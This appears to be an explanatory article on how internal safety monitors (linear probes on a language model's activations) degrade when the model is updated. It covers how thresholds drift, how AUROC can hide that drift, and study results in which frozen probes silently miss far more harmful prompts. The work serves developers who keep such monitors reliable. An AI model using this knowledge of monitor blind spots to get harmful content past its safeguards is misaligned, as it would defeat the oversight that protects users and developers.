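# Re-validating internal safety monitors after a model update

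## What an internal monitor is and how it depends on the model it reads

An internal monitor is a classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes as it processes text, and flags the text when those numbers resemble those the model produces on harmful material. AI developers run these monitors alongside ordinary text filters to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have also built them to detect deception by the model. A developer fits each monitor to one version of a model, approves it based on its test performance on that version, and then replaces the version, often within months. Re-validation means measuring that performance again on the updated model.

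### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in most current models. For each token, a layer computes an adjustment from the vectors of that token and earlier ones, then adds it to the token's vector. Engineers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is a token's vector at a given layer. Its length, the hidden size, is typically a few thousand numbers in the open-weight models researchers study (those whose weights anyone can download). The model uses the last layer's activation to compute a probability for every possible next token.

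Activations hold information about a text that the eventual reply may not show. Whether a request is harmful, for instance, corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of activations, so a weighted sum of the coordinates separates harmful prompts from benign ones fairly well. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that developers train on activations to detect one such property. (Some monitors start instead from sparse autoencoder features, the entries of a learned dictionary that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions.)

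The main attraction of a probe is that it adds little computation, because it reads activations the model has to compute anyway. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes these activations as intermediate results that normally go to waste. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

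### Building a linear probe

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) run 4,000 labelled prompts, half harmful and half benign, through the model. Each layer produces a table of activations for each prompt, with one row per token. The probe needs a single vector per prompt, so they average the rows (mean pooling) to get a vector h(x) for each prompt x.

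The coordinates of h(x) differ widely in scale, and the next step, standardisation, evens them out. For each coordinate, Shire and Kim compute the mean and the standard deviation over the training prompts, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. This gives a rescaled vector z(x). Logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a two-way classifier, then finds a list of weights w and an offset b such that the score

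s(x) = w·z(x) + b

comes out high for harmful prompts and low for benign ones. The product w·z multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds up the results. To choose the layer, Shire and Kim try every second one, hold out a fifth of the prompts in each of five random splits, and keep the layer that best ranks harmful prompts above benign ones on the held-out part.

To turn a score into a decision, the monitor needs a threshold, T, and flags any input whose score is at or above it. Shire and Kim set T using benign prompts held out from the probe's training. They take the smallest score that at most 1% of those prompts reach. With 1,000 benign prompts, T lands near the tenth-highest score, and with 5,000, near the fiftieth. A handful of prompts with unusually high scores therefore determine T, and therefore how often the monitor raises an alarm. A different draw of benign prompts would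 have given a different T, so Shire and Kim redrew the split 1,000 times and averaged their results.

Developers vary almost every step of this process. Mean pooling works badly on long inputs because averaging dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that a mean-pooled linear probe tested at Google DeepMind missed 14% of short cyberattack prompts and 99% of attacks inside very long ones. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, tests one remedy, which is to score every token, smooth the scores with a moving average and take the highest value. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues went further and joined the activations of all layers into one long vector.

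Methods for choosing the threshold T also differ. Kramár and colleagues choose the value that minimises a weighted sum of errors, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, rather than fixing a false-alarm rate in advance. Whichever rule a developer uses, T depends on scores that one particular model produced.

### Rates, ranking and the operating point

A monitor's operating point is its false-positive rate (the share of benign inputs it flags) and its true-positive rate (the share of harmful inputs it flags) at the threshold in use. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores above a randomly chosen benign one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

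Suppose a developer tests a probe on 100 benign prompts and 4 harmful ones. One benign prompt scores 2.6, five score between 1.6 and 2.0, thirteen between 1.0 and 1.5, and the other eighty-one below 0.8. The harmful prompts score 4.1, 3.2, 2.4 and 0.9. To flag 1% of benign prompts, the developer sets T at 2.6, which catches two of the four harmful prompts. AUROC is the fraction of the 400 pairs of one harmful and one benign prompt in which the harmful prompt scores higher. The top two harmful prompts each outscore all 100 benign ones, the third outscores 99 and the last outscores 81, so the AUROC is 380/400, or 0.95.

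Now let every score rise by exactly 1 while T stays at 2.6.

| | Original scores | All scores raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1% | 6% |
| True-positive rate | 50% | 75% |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The prompts are still ranked in the same order, so AUROC is unchanged, but the monitor now raises six times as many false alarms. On a million benign conversations a day, that is 60,000 flags instead of the 10,000 the developer planned for.

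Even without any shift, a probe can have a good AUROC and only a modest detection rate. Shire and Kim fitted a probe to Mistral-7B v0.1, an open-weight model, and tested it on a public set of harmful and benign prompts. Its AUROC was 0.917, but at the 1% threshold it flagged only 40% of the harmful prompts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues consider ordinary AUROC unreliable at the low false-positive rates where a production monitor must operate. They use a version that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, spaced logarithmically.

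### The parts that belong to one model version

Almost nothing in the recipe is independent of the model. A developer who wants to move a monitor to a new version has to account for each of these parts:

| Part of the monitor | Why it belongs to one version |
|---|---|
| Layer index | The developer chose the layer that worked best in the old model. |
| Hidden size | The weight list w has one entry for every coordinate of the activation. |
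| Tokeniser | It decides where the text divides, and so which activations enter the average. |
| Chat template | It wraps the user's message in markers and sometimes default instructions, which alter the activations that follow. |
| Scaling statistics | The means and standard deviations come from the old model's activations. |
| Weights w and offset b | Training fitted them to the old model's activations. |
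| Threshold T | It is a cut-off among the old model's scores on benign prompts. |

A change in hidden size is the easiest to notice, because the probe's old weights no longer fit the vector and the software stops with an error. Shire and Kim had to leave out the update from Google's Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 for this reason. The other mismatches are harder to notice because the probe still returns a number for every prompt. For example, the tokeniser's vocabulary grew from 32,000 to 32,768 entries between two releases of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a default block of system text before the conversation, which Llama-3-8B-Instruct did not, so the two models receive different text for the same user message.

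A monitor is frozen if the developer changes the model but keeps the monitor's weights, layer, input scaling and threshold the same. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes this as an implicit contract that the new model must keep representing the property where the old one did. Training the new model does not enforce that contract unless the developer takes steps to do so.

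A text classifier is less affected by a model update. Llama Guard, for example, is a separate language model that Meta fine-tuned to label prompts and replies, and it reads text rather than activations. Duan notes that this makes such guardrails easier to reuse across models but gives them no access to the model's internal state. If the classifier reads only prompts, a stored prompt gets the same score before and after the update. If it reads replies, the alarm rate can change even if the classifier doesn't, because the new model phrases things differently, refuses different requests and may write longer replies. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a design halfway between a probe and a separate classifier. They retrained only the last layer or last few layers of the guarded model as a classifier and reused all the computation below. Because that classifier takes the guarded model's activations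 as input, it depends on the model version as much as a probe does.

### Where developers use internal monitors

Google DeepMind has put probes for detecting misuse into user-facing versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues write that the findings of their published study informed the deployment. The study used Gemini 2.5 Flash and looked at prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks.

Anthropic uses a linear probe to screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe the version that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probe reads that model's activations and sent about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier during a month-long trial in December 2025. They call the trial a shadow deployment, which usually means that a system scores live traffic without acting on it.

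The practice has since spread to other risks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes to flag potential cyber misuse in real time. Anthropic said in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.6 that it had developed six new cybersecurity probes for that model. The security vendor NeuralTrust describes the same arrangement, a probe on all traffic with a classifier behind it, for Claude Opus 5.

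It is much less clear how often developers leave a monitor frozen under a new model. Shire and Kim say their study assumes that they do, but Anthropic built six new probes for Opus 4.6, which suggests that it at least sometimes starts afresh. A new probe also needs its own validation. The work multiplies with the number of models in service. Anthropic's support page on its cyber safeguards, for example, lists Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, with safeguards that vary by the customer's level of access.

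### Kinds of model update

A model update is any change to the deployed model, and many updates are far smaller than a new product name would suggest.

- A version release replaces a model with its successor, as when Meta followed Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B.
- A post-training step takes an existing model and trains it to follow instructions or to match human preferences. The open-weight model OLMo 2 has public checkpoints from before and after each such step, which makes it useful for research.
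- Fine-tuning continues the training on new data for a particular purpose. It often produces an adapter, a small set of additional weights that the operator loads at run time or merges into the model. LoRA is the most common kind.
- Quantisation stores the model's weights, and in some schemes its activations, with fewer bits so that the model runs more cheaply. A variant called QLoRA trains an adapter on top of a quantised model.
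- A configuration or template change alters how the model processes its input. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, one constant in the encoding of word positions went from 10,000 to 1,000,000, and a limit on how far back each layer could look disappeared.

One update can belong to several of these kinds. Of the 18 numbered pairs of models in Shire and Kim's study, seven differ in configuration as well as weights, and in three of their comparisons the text that reaches the model also changes. They do not try to separate the effects of these changes, which would also be difficult for a developer with a malfunctioning monitor.

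The party that changes the model is not always the party that runs the monitor. A company that builds on someone else's model may receive a release it did not schedule and know nothing about the training data. Shire and Kim assume a deployer in this position, who has the new weights, the old monitor and a stored set of benign prompts, but gets no new labels. A developer that trains its own models knows far more and can test a monitor before release.

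Either way, someone has to decide what to measure again after an update and which data to use. Measuring the false-positive rate requires only benign prompts, while measuring the true-positive rate requires labelled harmful ones, which are harder to collect and riskier to keep. Someone must also show the result to whoever relies on the monitor, such as the company's safety team, a customer or a regulator. Direct measurements of how updates affect these monitors come mostly from 2026 preprints on open-weight models. The models that Duan and Shire and Kim tested have roughly two to nine billion parameters, probably far fewer than the largest commercial systems.

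## How a model update shifts a monitor's scores

A frozen monitor does the same arithmetic after an update as before it, but on different activations. Suppose a prompt x has the activation h(x) in the old model and h′(x) in the new one. Take the difference h′(x) − h(x), divide each coordinate by the standard deviation stored with the monitor, and call the result δ(x). The stored means and the offset b are the same in both scores and cancel out, so the new score is

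s′(x) = s(x) + w·δ(x)

The product w·δ(x) equals the length of w times the length of δ(x) times the cosine of the angle between them. If an activation moves at right angles to w, the cosine is zero and the score stays the same, however far the activation moves. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) uses the term "probe-invisible subspace" for the directions that a given set of probes cannot detect. For a single linear probe that reads 4,096 coordinates, this subspace has 4,095 dimensions.

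A model can therefore change a lot without affecting the monitor, but a movement almost at right angles to the probe's direction, w, can still matter if it is long enough. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 for 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset for safety training. The average benign activation moved 51 units (measuring each coordinate in its own standard deviations) at nearly 88 degrees to w. The cosine was 0.041, so the movement along w was about 2 units (0.041 × 51). Scores on harmful prompts also rose, and the monitor flagged 27 percentage points more of them at its old threshold. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the average benign activation moved 29 units with a cosine of −0.001, and detection of harmful prompts rose by only 4 percentage points. Each result comes from a single training run.

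### Four effects on the scores

The update's effect on the monitor depends on how w·δ(x) varies from prompt to prompt. The four effects below are described separately, although a real update can combine them.

- Translation: w·δ(x) is the same for every prompt, so all scores rise or fall together.
- Change of spread: the scores within a class move further apart or closer together.
- Rotation: the new model still separates harmful prompts from benign ones, but along a different direction, and w picks up less of the difference.
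- Loss of signal: the new model no longer separates the two classes at that layer, so a new linear probe would do no better than the old one.

Suppose benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. With T at 2.326, the monitor flags 1% of benign prompts and 75% of harmful ones. A random harmful score minus a random benign one has mean 3 and standard deviation √2. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, which is Φ(3/√2), or 0.983, where Φ(a) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a.

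| Change after the update | Benign flagged | Harmful flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Every score falls by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |
| Every score rises by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
| Every score is multiplied by 1.2 | 2.6% | 86% | 0.983 |
| Benign spread alone widens by 20% | 2.6% | 75% | 0.973 |
| Separating direction rotates by 30° | 1% | 61% | 0.967 |
| Signal disappears | 1% | 1% | 0.5 |

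The last two rows assume that benign scores stay where they were. In the rotation row, the gap between the two means shrinks from 3 to 3 × cos 30°, or 2.6.

When every score falls by 1, operators get about 440 false alarms per million benign prompts instead of 10,000, but they can't tell from those numbers that the monitor now misses most harmful prompts. Shire and Kim say that a monitor fails open when its false-positive rate falls to half or less, and fails closed when the rate at least doubles, as it does here when every score rises by 0.5. In this example, a rise of only 0.27 doubles the false-positive rate and a fall of only 0.25 halves it. If a monitor is set to flag one benign prompt in 1,000, an even smaller rise of 0.21 doubles its rate. The monitor failed open or closed in 11 of Shire and Kim's 18 main comparisons.

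### What AUROC detects

Adding a constant to every score leaves AUROC unchanged, as the earlier example with 104 prompts showed. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on statistical estimates made from proxy measurements, includes a short proof that the same holds for any transformation that preserves the order of the scores. Multiplying by a positive constant also preserves the order, so the first four rows of the table have the same AUROC.

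Widening only the benign scores changes one class and not the other, so it can change the order in which examples rank. In that row, AUROC falls by only 0.01 while false alarms rise to 2.6 times their old number, so a developer who watched only AUROC would probably not investigate. Changes in spread also matter in practice, since Shire and Kim explained the measured false-positive rates better with the mean and spread of benign scores than with the mean alone.

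In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) tested translation and a partial loss of signal on artificial data, where the cause of each change was known. A large translation left AUROC at 0.804, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5% to 55%, not much better than guessing. Varshney argues that this is a realistic concern for quantised models because some quantisation schemes add a fixed offset to each coordinate. Weakening the signal lowered AUROC to 0.759 at 0.6 of its original strength and to 0.670 at 0.3.

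The two problems need different repairs. Varshney compared the frozen probe with one retrained on the altered data, and measured how much of the accuracy gap a new threshold could close. The new threshold closed 91% of the gap after the large translation, but only 17% and 37% after the two reductions in signal. Changing the threshold moves the cutoff but can't correct how the monitor ranks prompts. *proxymate* reaches the same conclusion from its proof, that poor ranking requires a new measure because rescaling the old one won't help.

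When a probe's AUROC falls, a developer can also train a fresh probe on the new model's activations to find out whether the signal has rotated or disappeared. The fall alone can't distinguish the two. If the fresh probe works well, the model still represents the distinction and the old probe is reading the wrong direction. If it fails too, the distinction is gone from that layer, or at least a linear probe can no longer recover it. Duan ran this comparison on probes that had lost accuracy and found that retraining recovered most of the loss, so in those cases the update had mostly moved the signal and left it intact. Shire and Kim put the median recovery at 98% over 42 cases.

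### Carrying a probe from a base model to its successors

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) is the most direct study of rotation. It starts from four base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Each has two successors, the developer's own instruction-tuned chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation. Distillation here means fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples curated with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

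Tsatsos trained a probe on each base model with XSTest, a public set of 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts written to match them. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. A probe that only picked up on alarming words would do badly on this set. To make the test harder, Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups by kind of alarming wording and always tested the probe on a group left out of its training. Tsatsos then applied the probe to each successor, keeping the probe's weights, layer and input scaling unchanged.

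Tsatsos also measured how far each update rotated the "safety direction", which runs from the average activation on safe prompts to the average activation on unsafe prompts.

| Base model | AUROC on the base model | Distilled: rotation | Distilled: AUROC change | Instruction-tuned: rotation | Instruction-tuned: AUROC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
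| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

The safety direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC never fell by more than 0.011 and rose in five of the eight cases. The study does not rule out a moderate loss, since the 95% interval around the change of −0.003 for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B extends down to −0.045. Tsatsos describes the observed accuracy as similar but does not claim equivalence, and warns that even these intervals are too narrow because the eight rounds of testing share most of their training prompts.

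Some apparent rotation comes from the choice of prompts, because an average over a few hundred activations is only an estimate. Varshney calculated how closely two estimates of the same direction should agree when the model has not changed. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, estimates from separate halves of a prompt set had cosines of 0.978 to 0.994, which corresponds to angles of 6 to 12 degrees. A small reported angle can therefore be pure noise. Sampling noise does not explain Tsatsos's results, because the angles are larger, the old and new directions come from the same prompts, and correcting for noise barely changed the cosines.

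Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than the median. Distillation rotated these by amounts comparable to the safety direction, and it rotated the direction for prompt length more than the safety direction in all four families. An angle of 30 to 35 degrees therefore seems ordinary for this kind of update and a poor reason to raise an alarm.

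### Why the angle is a poor guide

If the activations of the two classes formed round clouds, a frozen probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation that a new probe could achieve, or 87% for a rotation of θ = 30 degrees. Real clouds are not round, and the actual fraction can differ greatly from cos θ.

In a hypothetical model, the average harmful and benign activations lie 3 units apart along the probe's direction, w. An update preserves this gap and adds a difference of 1.73 units along a second coordinate, to which the probe gives no weight. The line between the two averages turns by 30 degrees, but the frozen probe's average scores are still 3 units apart. How much a new probe would gain depends on the noise in the second coordinate. If prompts of the same class have a standard deviation of 1 unit in both coordinates, a new probe reaches a separation of 3.46 standard deviations,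 and the frozen probe achieves 87% of that. If the standard deviation along the second coordinate is 3 units instead, noise hides most of the added difference. A new probe then reaches only 3.06, and the frozen probe achieves 98% of that.

Tsatsos found something similar in the distilled models. Inverting the worked example's AUROC formula converts each measured AUROC to a separation. On the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the frozen probe's AUROC of 0.875 corresponds to a separation of 1.63, and the 0.881 of a probe trained on that model corresponds to 1.67. The frozen probe therefore kept 98% of the available separation, compared with the 82% that the cosine predicted. The other three distilled models kept 88%, 92% and 95%, against predictions of 82% to 86%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation is at right angles to w, but treats the pattern as exploratory because it is based on four values.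 Among the instruction-tuned models, two kept more than the cosine predicted and two kept less.

A second reason is that an update can make the classes easier to separate while rotating the direction that separates them. In all eight cases, a probe trained on the successor did better than the base model's probe had done on the base model. Instruction tuning of Qwen2.5-14B increased the available separation by about 30%. The frozen probe captured only 88% of this larger separation, less than the 95% that a rotation of 17 degrees would suggest, but it still had the largest AUROC gain in the table. The angle alone would not have predicted that gain.

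Quantisation can also rotate a direction. Varshney simulated 4-bit quantisation of the small Qwen model and found that the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts turned by about 15 degrees, more than sampling noise could explain. Varshney detected no movement at 8 bits. Duan found that probes on other models ranked prompts almost as well after quantisation as before, even at 4 bits. Tsatsos advises measuring directly whether a probe still works rather than inferring it from the similarity of two directions.

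### Prompts that sound harmful but are benign

Tsatsos repeated the test on prompts not used in training. Most came from OR-Bench, a public benchmark of refusals, and included 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation classified as safe, and 655 that it classified as toxic. The probes ranked these much less well than the XSTest prompts, with AUROCs of 0.669 to 0.840 on the base models. On the successor models, the AUROCs changed by −0.015 to +0.053, so the probes again worked about as well as they had on the base models.

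The probes had not worked very well as filters, however. Tsatsos used the default threshold of logistic regression, a score of zero, at which the estimated probability of harm is one half. On the base models, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of 500 ordinary instructions, but also 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. A comparison with a simple classifier that used only the prompts' text suggests why. The probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on XSTest but by only 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench, and Tsatsos concludes that they partly detect the appearance of harm.

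On the distilled models, the same probes at the same threshold flagged 38% to 68% of these benign prompts, while AUROC on OR-Bench changed by between −0.015 and +0.042. A uniform upward shift in the scores would produce this pattern, but a wider spread could too. For toxic prompts, Tsatsos reports the share flagged only on the base models, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart.

The choice of prompts also affects scores. In Tsatsos's tests, a threshold set to catch 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts on the same base models. A developer who wants to isolate the effect of an update therefore has to run the same prompts through the old and new models.

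Tsatsos judged reuse by AUROC, so did not test what happens to a threshold set for a chosen false-positive rate. The default threshold had no such target, and Tsatsos did not validate it on any data. Tsatsos also gave every model raw text, without the chat format people normally use with the instruction-tuned ones. The finding that probes transfer is good evidence that the old direction still ranks prompts about as well in these model families, but it does not show how many alarms the monitor would raise.

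Tsatsos's study and Shire and Kim's both cover the update from Llama-3.1-8B to its instruction-tuned version, with raw text as input. Tsatsos's probe gained 0.017 AUROC. Shire and Kim's probe, which they trained on different prompts, gained 0.004, but its false-positive rate roughly doubled at a threshold set to flag 1% of benign prompts.

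## Which updates degrade monitors, and by how much

Two studies supply most of the direct measurements. Duan made quantised and fine-tuned copies of two open-weight models and tested whether frozen probes still ranked prompts correctly. Fine-tuning made the rankings much worse, while quantisation worsened them only very slightly. Shire and Kim compared public releases and tested whether frozen thresholds still gave the alarm rate they were set for. They found that ranking had worsened very little, but in one case the false-positive rate rose fifteenfold.

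### Quantisation and fine-tuning

Duan started from Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained linear probes to detect four properties:

- Harmfulness: whether a prompt from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, carries a label of harmful.
- Personal data: whether a text contains items such as names or account numbers.
- Refusal: whether an XSTest prompt is unsafe or only sounds unsafe.
- High stakes: whether a synthetic prompt describes a high-stakes or a low-stakes situation on the same topic.

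Each monitor had at most 1,000 labelled examples, with 70% for training and the rest for testing. The probes read the activation at the last token of the prompt. Duan placed them at six depths, from layer 4 to layer 24, and trained five at each depth on different subsamples.

Duan then applied twelve updates. Five were forms of quantisation, three of them available only for the Qwen model. Three were LoRA adapters, which Duan trained to follow general instructions, to behave safely or to rewrite text without personal data. Three more merged those adapters into the model's weights. The last was a QLoRA adapter for safety, trained on a 4-bit model.

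Duan completed 2,520 cells, each a combination of one model, monitor, update, layer and probe. Before the full run, Duan defined a big drop as a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and an operational failure as an AUROC below 0.70 after the update. Only probes that had reached an AUROC of 0.75 on the original model counted.

| Update | Cells | Median AUROC change | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
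| 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, loaded at run time | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast holds for cutoffs from 0.03 to 0.07. Across that range, fewer than 7% of quantisation cells had a big drop, compared with more than 35% in each fine-tuning family. Duan's explanation is that quantisation aims to keep the model's outputs the same and tends to preserve its activations too, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint.

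However, the number of cells overstates the amount of independent evidence. The 2,520 cells come from 21 updated models, with 120 cells each. The merged adapters are also close to duplicates of the ones loaded at run time, and big drops occurred in almost exactly the same cells for both. This shows that the new weights caused the damage, not the way they were served, but it also means that the fine-tuning results rest on four training runs per model. Duan repeated the safety adapter's training with three random seeds, and the median AUROC change varied by up to 0.024, which is fairly large compared with a typical loss of 0.037.

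QLoRA looks like the worst update in the table, and Duan concludes that quantisation becomes riskier when combined with adaptation. But the QLoRA row contains only a safety adapter, while the LoRA rows average over safety, privacy and general instructions, so some of the difference could come from the training data.

### Differences between monitors

The same updates had very different effects on the four monitors. The medians below cover all twelve updates, including the nearly harmless quantisation.

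| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median AUROC change | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

The personal-data probes were the weakest to begin with, which partly explains why so many ended up below 0.70. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also trained the model on the kind of text these probes classify, but that can't fully explain the drop. In a smaller set of tests, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.13 to 0.15 under all three fine-tunes, including the two that didn't target personal data. Duan suggests that fine-tuning may displace fine details of a text, such as an account number, more easily than a broad property like harmfulness, because the details may occupy weaker directions in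 the activations.

The refusal probes barely changed, even after safety training. Retraining a behaviour therefore doesn't necessarily break the monitor for it. Tsatsos transferred probes from base models to their successors using the same XSTest prompts and also found little change in AUROC.

A small drop in AUROC can accompany a larger drop in detection at a low false-positive rate. The median AUROC of those probes fell by only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts they detected at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. The detection figure is noisy because a test set of at most 300 prompts has about 150 benign ones, so a 1% rate allows only one or two false alarms.

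These results all concern probes that read the user's prompt. Duan also tested probes that read the model's reply, in 12 cells, and their AUROC fell by 0.082, compared with 0.030 for prompt probes. Twelve cells are too few to estimate the gap reliably, but they give no reason to expect reply monitors to degrade less.

The earlier finding that retraining recovers most of the loss is based on 42 of Duan's cells, which had a median recovery of 0.981. This suggests drift rather than erasure, but the median gives little information about the worst cells, some of which could have permanently lost part of the signal.

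### Public releases at a fixed threshold

Shire and Kim measured how many benign prompts a frozen threshold flags after an update, which Duan did not report. They made 18 comparisons covering 16 public updates. In each, they set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts on the old model, then applied the unchanged monitor to the new one.

Shire and Kim worked in two phases. In the first, six of the seven updates turned a base model into the developer's instruction-tuned version, and the seventh replaced the Llama-3-8B base model with Llama-3.1-8B. Both models received raw text. The probes used prompts from Aegis 2.0, a public safety dataset. They repeated two of the updates on WildGuardMix, for a total of nine comparisons.

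| First phase: update | Dataset | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts flagged, before → after | AUROC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | −0.006 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 71% → 89% | −0.004 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | +0.001 |
| Llama-3-8B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 2.4 | 42% → 54% | +0.005 |
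| Llama-3-8B, base to instruct | WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 70% → 80% | +0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 2.2 | 41% → 54% | +0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | +0.004 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 3.1 | 38% → 57% | +0.004 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | Aegis 2.0 | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.000 |

The monitor failed closed in eight of the nine comparisons, meaning its false-positive rate at least doubled. The largest rise was for Mistral on Aegis 2.0, from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 in the table is an average of ratios over many random splits, so it differs from the ratio of those two rates.) The monitor also caught more harmful prompts in all eight cases, so the updates led to more false alarms, not more missed attacks.

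The second phase covered nine updates, mostly to models that were already instruction-tuned. Four were new releases and five were post-training steps, including supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. All nine comparisons used WildGuardMix, and the instruction-tuned models received prompts in their own chat format.

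| Second phase: update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts flagged, before → after | AUROC change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | −0.004 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | −0.001 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.03 | 74% → 70% | −0.004 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73% → 74% | −0.001 |
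| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | +0.003 |
| OLMo-2-7B, SFT to DPO | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.000 |
| OLMo-2-7B, DPO to final | 1.06 | 83% → 84% | 0.000 |
| Tulu-3-8B, SFT to DPO | 0.8 | 83% → 78% | −0.001 |
| Tulu-3-8B, DPO to final | 0.9 | 83% → 81% | 0.000 |

Here the monitor failed closed twice and failed open once, and the failure open is the study's most worrying result. Between two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful prompts that the monitor caught fell from 0.738 to 0.365, while AUROC fell by only 0.004. Both versions received the same text, so a change of format can't explain the fall. The update changed both the model's weights and how it encodes word positions, and nobody has separated the two effects. One case also can't show how often updates cause this kind of failure.

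The eight failures in one phase and three in the other don't establish that base-to-instruct updates are more likely to degrade monitors, because the phases differ not only in the kind of update but also in the input format, the mix of datasets and the tokens that the probe averages over. Shire and Kim chose the second set of updates by a rule they had written down in advance, but no record of such a rule survives for the first.

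### How firm the release results are

AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 comparisons, and none would have counted as damaged under Duan's criteria. The false-positive results are less uniform. In four of the ten comparisons that failed closed, the range of ratios over the random splits includes values below two, so their classification could change with a different set of benign prompts.

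A threshold set on 1,000 benign prompts misses its 1% target somewhat even on the model it was made for, so Shire and Kim also ran a stricter test of whether the miss on the new model was clearly larger. In the seven Aegis 2.0 comparisons, it was clearly larger for only the Mistral and Gemma updates with a 1% target, but for six of the seven with a 5% target. A 5% threshold is steadier because it depends on about fifty prompts rather than ten, but Shire and Kim found that this did not fully explain the difference.

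Judged by the doubling criterion, a looser target gives the opposite impression. At a 5% target, the false-positive rate at least doubled in only five of the 18 comparisons, and halved in one. The five comparisons that met the criterion at 1% but not at 5% had ratios between 2.1 and 3.2 at 1% and between 1.6 and 1.8 at 5%, so the false-positive rate still rose in all of them. A developer can't assume that a result at one target rate holds at another.

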